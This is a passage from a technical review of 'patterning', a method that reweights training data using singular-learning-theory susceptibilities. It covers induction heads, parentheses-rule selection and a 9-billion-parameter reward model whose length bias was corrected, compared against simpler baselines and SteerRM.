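Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose using renormalisation to find a network's parts. Renormalisation is a set of techniques from physics, independent of singular learning theory. Physicists average over a system's fine details, describe what remains with fewer variables, and track how much the discarded details could matter. Applied to a network, this would give descriptions at several levels of detail. For example, a larger autoencoder may divide a feature for scientists into separate features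 for Einstein and Turing. Braun and colleagues treat such splitting as a fault, but Greenspan and colleagues compare it to viewing the same structure at a finer resolution. Their proposal is a research programme rather than a tested method, and it is unclear what to average together. Physicists can average neighbouring atoms in a magnet, but "near" in a network could mean adjacent tokens, related texts or similar activations, and averaging over the wrong neighbours could make the description harder to understand.

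## A 9-billion-parameter reward model corrected through its training data

Patterning changes a model through its training data, so researchers don't need to know which weight to edit or which head to switch off. They measure how the model responds to each training example, calculate how much each example should count to produce a chosen change, and train again with the examples weighted accordingly. Wang and Murfet call this the dual of interpretability because it starts from the desired result and works back to the data that would produce it.

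### One weight for each training example

Patterning begins with a matrix χ of susceptibilities, with one row for each measured quantity, or observable, and one column for each training example. An observable might be the loss when only one head varies, or the loss on a set of test questions. Each training example j is given the weight 1 + αs_j, where α sets the strength of the intervention. To first order, this changes the averages of the observables over the local posterior by αβ·χs, where β is the inverse temperature.

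To run this backwards, researchers choose a target t, a list of desired changes, and solve χs = t. With many more examples than observables there are many solutions, and the pseudo-inverse gives the one with the smallest sum of squares:

s = χᵀ(χχᵀ)⁻¹t

In this invented example, a reward model, which scores answers, wrongly favours long ones. The right answer is longer on easy questions and shorter on hard ones. The target is to raise the loss on easy questions by 1 and lower the loss on hard questions by 1.

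| Training pair | Easy loss | Hard loss | s | Weight at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: long right answer preferred to short wrong one | −2 | 1 | −0.33 | 0.67 |
| B: short right answer preferred to long wrong one | 1 | −2 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| C: right answer preferred, equal lengths | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| D: wrong answer preferred, equal lengths | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The matrix χχᵀ has 10 on its diagonal and 1 elsewhere. Solving 10a + b = 1 and a + 10b = −1 gives a = 1/9 and b = −1/9, so each s is the easy entry minus the hard entry, divided by 9. Pair D is mislabelled and makes both losses worse, but it keeps its full weight because the target is only for the two losses to move in opposite directions. At α = 4, pair A would have a weight of −0.33, which would train the model to prefer the wrong answer.

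Elliott and Murfet warn that the pseudo-inverse magnifies errors in weak patterns of response, because it divides by each pattern's strength σ. Measuring a strength 0.05 too high lowers its inverse from 1 to about 0.95 if the true strength is 1, but from 10 to about 6.7 if it is 0.1. They recommend replacing 1/σ with σ/(σ² + λ) for some small positive λ, which damps the weak patterns.

### Growing and preventing induction heads

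Wang and Murfet first tried patterning on the two-layer transformer from the earlier sections, where the second pattern in the response matrix separates the induction circuit from the other heads. When the target is exactly one pattern across heads, the pseudo-inverse returns the matching pattern across tokens. They therefore reweighted each token's loss according to its score on that pattern. They gave the tokens most strongly linked to induction a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4 and kept ordinary tokens at 1. They trained four models at each setting.

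With a weight of 0, induction heads hardly formed. With a weight of 2 or 4, they formed earlier and attended more strongly to the right tokens. Models trained on unchanged data usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

Attention patterns confirm this change without relying on susceptibilities. But the reweighted tokens are mostly repeats of earlier sequences, and excluding repeats from the loss removes the main reason for induction heads to form, however the repeats are found. A simple search for repeated sequences might have worked as well with far less computation, since calculating the weights took about 500 times as much as training the model.

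### Choosing between two rules for parentheses

The second experiment is about choosing between two algorithms that fit the training data equally well. A small transformer has to decide whether a string of parentheses is properly nested. One rule, Equal-Count, only checks that there are as many closing parentheses as opening ones. The other, Nested, also checks that no closing parenthesis comes before its matching opening one. The training data leave out strings such as ))((, on which the rules disagree, so a model can reach perfect training accuracy with either. Its accuracy on the omitted strings is close to 1 if it learned Nested and close to 0 if it learned Equal-Count.

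When two solutions have equal loss, the posterior favours the one with the lower LLC, so Wang and Murfet tried to change the two LLCs. They measured the susceptibilities of 1,024 training strings in three models of each kind and examined the strings with the largest differences. Two types stood out:

- "Almost nested" strings would be correct without their last two closing parentheses. Adding more of them should raise the LLC of Nested solutions.
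- "Almost equal" strings have two parentheses too many of one kind, and for much of their length they have closed more parentheses than they have opened. Adding more of them should raise the LLC of Equal-Count solutions.

They generated more strings of each type, substituted them for some of the other incorrect strings, and trained 100 models on each dataset.

| Training data | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
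|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More almost nested strings | 0.004 |
| More almost equal strings | 0.497 |

Both changes went in the predicted direction, but the LLC measurements support the explanation only for the first. The almost nested strings raised the LLC of Nested models and hardly affected the others. The almost equal strings lowered the LLC of every model, especially Nested models, although they should have raised it for Equal-Count models. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a linear approximation.

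A simpler explanation is also possible. An almost nested string breaks the nesting rule only in its last two symbols, where the count is also wrong, so counting exactly helps a model with these strings. An almost equal string usually breaks the rule much earlier, so checking the order helps. Gradient descent could respond to these differences regardless of the two solutions' LLCs.

### From the posterior to gradient descent

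Patterning tests the assumption that gradient descent finds the solutions the Bayesian posterior favours, which the theory cannot yet prove. Susceptibilities and LLCs describe the posterior, but the retrained models come from gradient descent. If the two processes had nothing in common, data weights calculated from the posterior should not steer gradient descent. Wang and Murfet state that their reasoning relies on this assumption, and they count their results as evidence for it.

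Scherlis and Belrose think the strongest version of the assumption, that training samples from the posterior, is probably false for real networks. Even Langevin sampling would have to run unrealistically long to do this, and ordinary gradient descent also departs from the posterior on small scales within a low-loss region. They find a weaker version reasonable, that the chance of training ending in a region depends on how much of the initial weight distribution the region contains.

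In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) argue for a closer match. They model the late stage of training as diffusion through a porous material. They conclude that, for reasonable training settings, training settles locally into a version of the posterior with a different temperature and a correction for which weight values it can reach.

The parentheses experiment depends only on the weaker version, because the two rules occupy different regions of weight space. The result is consistent with that version but is only modest evidence for it, because there is a simpler explanation. Any method that correctly identified the influential examples would also steer training, whether or not training resembles Bayesian updating.

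### A reward model that favours long answers

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, applied the method to a model with 9 billion weights. A reward model gives a score to each answer to a prompt, and developers use the scores to train chat models. It learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as preferred. The loss on a pair is

ℓ = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability. Reward models tend to favour long and heavily formatted answers. The data encourage this, because in open datasets the preferred answer is the longer one 56% to 63% of the time.

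The researchers started from Gemma 2 9B Instruct, an open language model from Google, and trained it on 74,508 pairs. They measured the bias with RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents right and wrong answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. The right answer has the more elaborate style on the easy split, the wrong answer does on the hard split, and the styles match on the normal split.

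The observables were the losses on these three splits. The target was (2, −1, −2), which raises the easy loss and lowers the other two. After calculating the weights, the researchers retrained the reward model from the same starting point. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five training runs with different random seeds. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | RewardBench 2 |
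|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Patterned, 3 observables | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Patterned, 15 observables | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With three observables, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on the hard split and fell by 14.0 on the easy split, leaving overall accuracy 0.4 points lower. The model relied less on style, which had raised its accuracy on easy questions and lowered it on hard ones. It became no better at recognising right answers when the answers matched in style.

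The averages combine very different results across subjects. In chat, the gap between easy and hard accuracy fell from 60.6 points to −0.4. In code, the bias was almost unchanged, with hard accuracy at 29.1% before the correction and 29.4% after.

Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure success. RewardBench 2 is more independent, but they consulted it when choosing the target and strength, so neither benchmark is a completely fresh test.

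The intervention was also too large for the linear formula to predict its effects. At the chosen strength, αβ is about 1, so the formula predicts that the hard loss will fall by about 2, although a model that gives both answers the same score has a loss of only 0.69. The researchers therefore used the theory to choose the direction of the change but found its size by trial and error. The formula also gave negative weights to 5.3% of the pairs. For those, the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers and dropped the minus sign, which only approximates a negative weight.

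### A failure traced to 2,112 training pairs

The largest side effect was on harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. The right response is to answer rather than refuse. On the easy versions, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

Since refusals are usually short, Wang and colleagues looked for training pairs in which the preferred answer had more than twice as many words as a rejected refusal, and found 2,112. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and 27.3% of them had negative weights. After the swap, the model was trained to prefer the refusal in the pairs with negative weights. Pairs with a similar difference in length but no refusal had an average weight of 0.56, so length explains about 60% of the reduction.

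To test the diagnosis, the researchers set the weights of the 2,112 pairs to 1 and trained again. Accuracy then fell by 13.3 points instead of 44.1, while the gain on the hard split stayed about the same, at 14.6 points. This is good evidence that these pairs caused much of the failure. Resetting the weights of an equal number of other pairs that had been heavily down-weighted would show whether refusals matter in particular.

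The second target used 15 observables, one for each RM-Bench split within each of five kinds of prompt, and avoided most of this failure without a manual correction. Accuracy on the easy versions of the harmless prompts fell by only 1.7 points. But the gain on the hard split was smaller, at 10.2 points, and the loss on RewardBench 2 grew from 1.4 points to 4.3.

### Simpler corrections

The three-observable weights have a correlation of −0.23 with the difference in length between the two answers, so length accounts for only about 5% of their variation. To test the effect of length alone, Wang and colleagues made a second set of weights that fall steadily as the preferred answer gets longer relative to the rejected one. They applied these weights to pairs whose length difference was within one standard deviation of the average and trained one model.

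| Training data, single runs | Easy | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 87.6 | 42.0 | 74.0 |
| Patterned, 3 observables | 74.0 | 54.3 | 72.5 |
| Length only | 46.3 | 72.0 | 64.6 |

The length-only weights overcorrected, leaving the model better on hard questions than on easy ones, but they were also much stronger than the patterning weights. They range from about −1.5 to 3.4, whereas the patterning weights have a standard deviation of 0.56. If the effects shrank in proportion, scaling the length-only weights down to match patterning's gain on hard questions would lower the model's score by about 17 points on easy questions and 4 on RewardBench 2, compared with 13.6 and 1.5 for patterning. Patterning still does better in this rough calculation, but by much less than in the table. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not tune the length-only baseline and that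 another strength might give a better trade-off.

*Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) describes another simple method, which separates pairs by whether the preferred answer is longer, samples the two groups to balance them, and adds a length penalty. Collecting more data can achieve much more than reweighting. Wang and colleagues list an 8-billion-parameter reward model, from a series built on 26 million curated pairs, that scores 86.5% on the hard split and 97.0% on the easy one.

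Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, correct the same bias inside the model without retraining. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 pairs of responses with the same content, one formatted and one not, and ran the pairs through existing sparse autoencoders. They picked the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to formatting, and set them to zero whenever the reward model scored an answer. Across six models based on Llama 3.1 8B, hard accuracy rose by 7.3 points on average. The largest gain was 10.3 points, or 13.2 when they chose the features using examples from RM-Bench itself, as patterning does.

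On the hard split, patterning's 14.2 points are comparable to SteerRM's best result, though the two methods were tested on different models. For the model that gained 10.3 points, easy accuracy fell by only 5.5 points and overall accuracy rose by 1.6. SteerRM also needs far less compute where suitable autoencoders exist. Patterning took about 2,000 hours on B200 chips to estimate the susceptibilities for Gemma, and it needs another training run for each target.

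SteerRM does locate the bias, since most of the formatting features are in layers 1 to 3. But Sun and colleagues searched only the first ten layers, because the autoencoders reconstructed later activations poorly. The early layers may detect formatting while later ones turn it into a higher score. *One Bias After Another* (2026) proposes another correction inside the model. This correction needs little labelled data but is meant for simple biases that come from misleading correlations.

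### A response without a location

Weights calculated on the 9-billion-parameter model also worked on other models in the Gemma 2 family without new measurements. The three-observable weights raised hard accuracy by 16.0 points in the 2-billion-parameter version and 13.6 in the 27-billion-parameter one. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gain was only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. Transfer between sizes saves computation and suggests that the weights mostly reflect the data and how similar models learn from them, rather than the internal arrangement of any one network.

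The susceptibilities did reflect a real property of the data. Part of the training set comes from OffsetBias, a collection that other researchers built to counter style bias. The calculation used no information about that purpose, but its results imply that giving these pairs more weight would, on average, raise the loss on easy chat questions and lower it on hard ones.

These results don't show where the model computes its preference for long answers. In the induction experiment, the observables were tied to attention heads, and attention patterns confirmed that the heads had changed. Here the observables are benchmark losses, which measure the model's errors but don't identify the components that produce them. The retrained model might have stopped using length, or it might still compute length and cancel its effect. It still responds to style on the harmless but alarming prompts, where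 it is right 89.1% of the time when the right answer has the plainer style and 52.2% of the time when the right answer has the more elaborate one.

The choice of observables also limits how much the result depends on singular learning theory. Elliott and Murfet show that if an observable has a nonzero slope at the trained weights, the leading term of its susceptibility is the classical influence function, at least when the minimum is not degenerate. Detecting higher-order structure requires an observable whose slope is zero at those weights, such as the excess training loss. A benchmark loss will usually have a nonzero slope, because training did not minimise it.

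The sampler's settings probably strengthen this effect. With nβ at 300 and a spring of strength 50,000, the spring outweighs the loss in every direction with a curvature below about 167. The leading term there is roughly the slope of the benchmark loss times the slope of the loss on the training pair, divided by the same constant. If this holds for most directions, the susceptibilities mainly measure how well the two gradients line up. Researchers could calculate that alignment directly with much less compute, and retraining on data weighted by it would show whether sampling the posterior adds anything.
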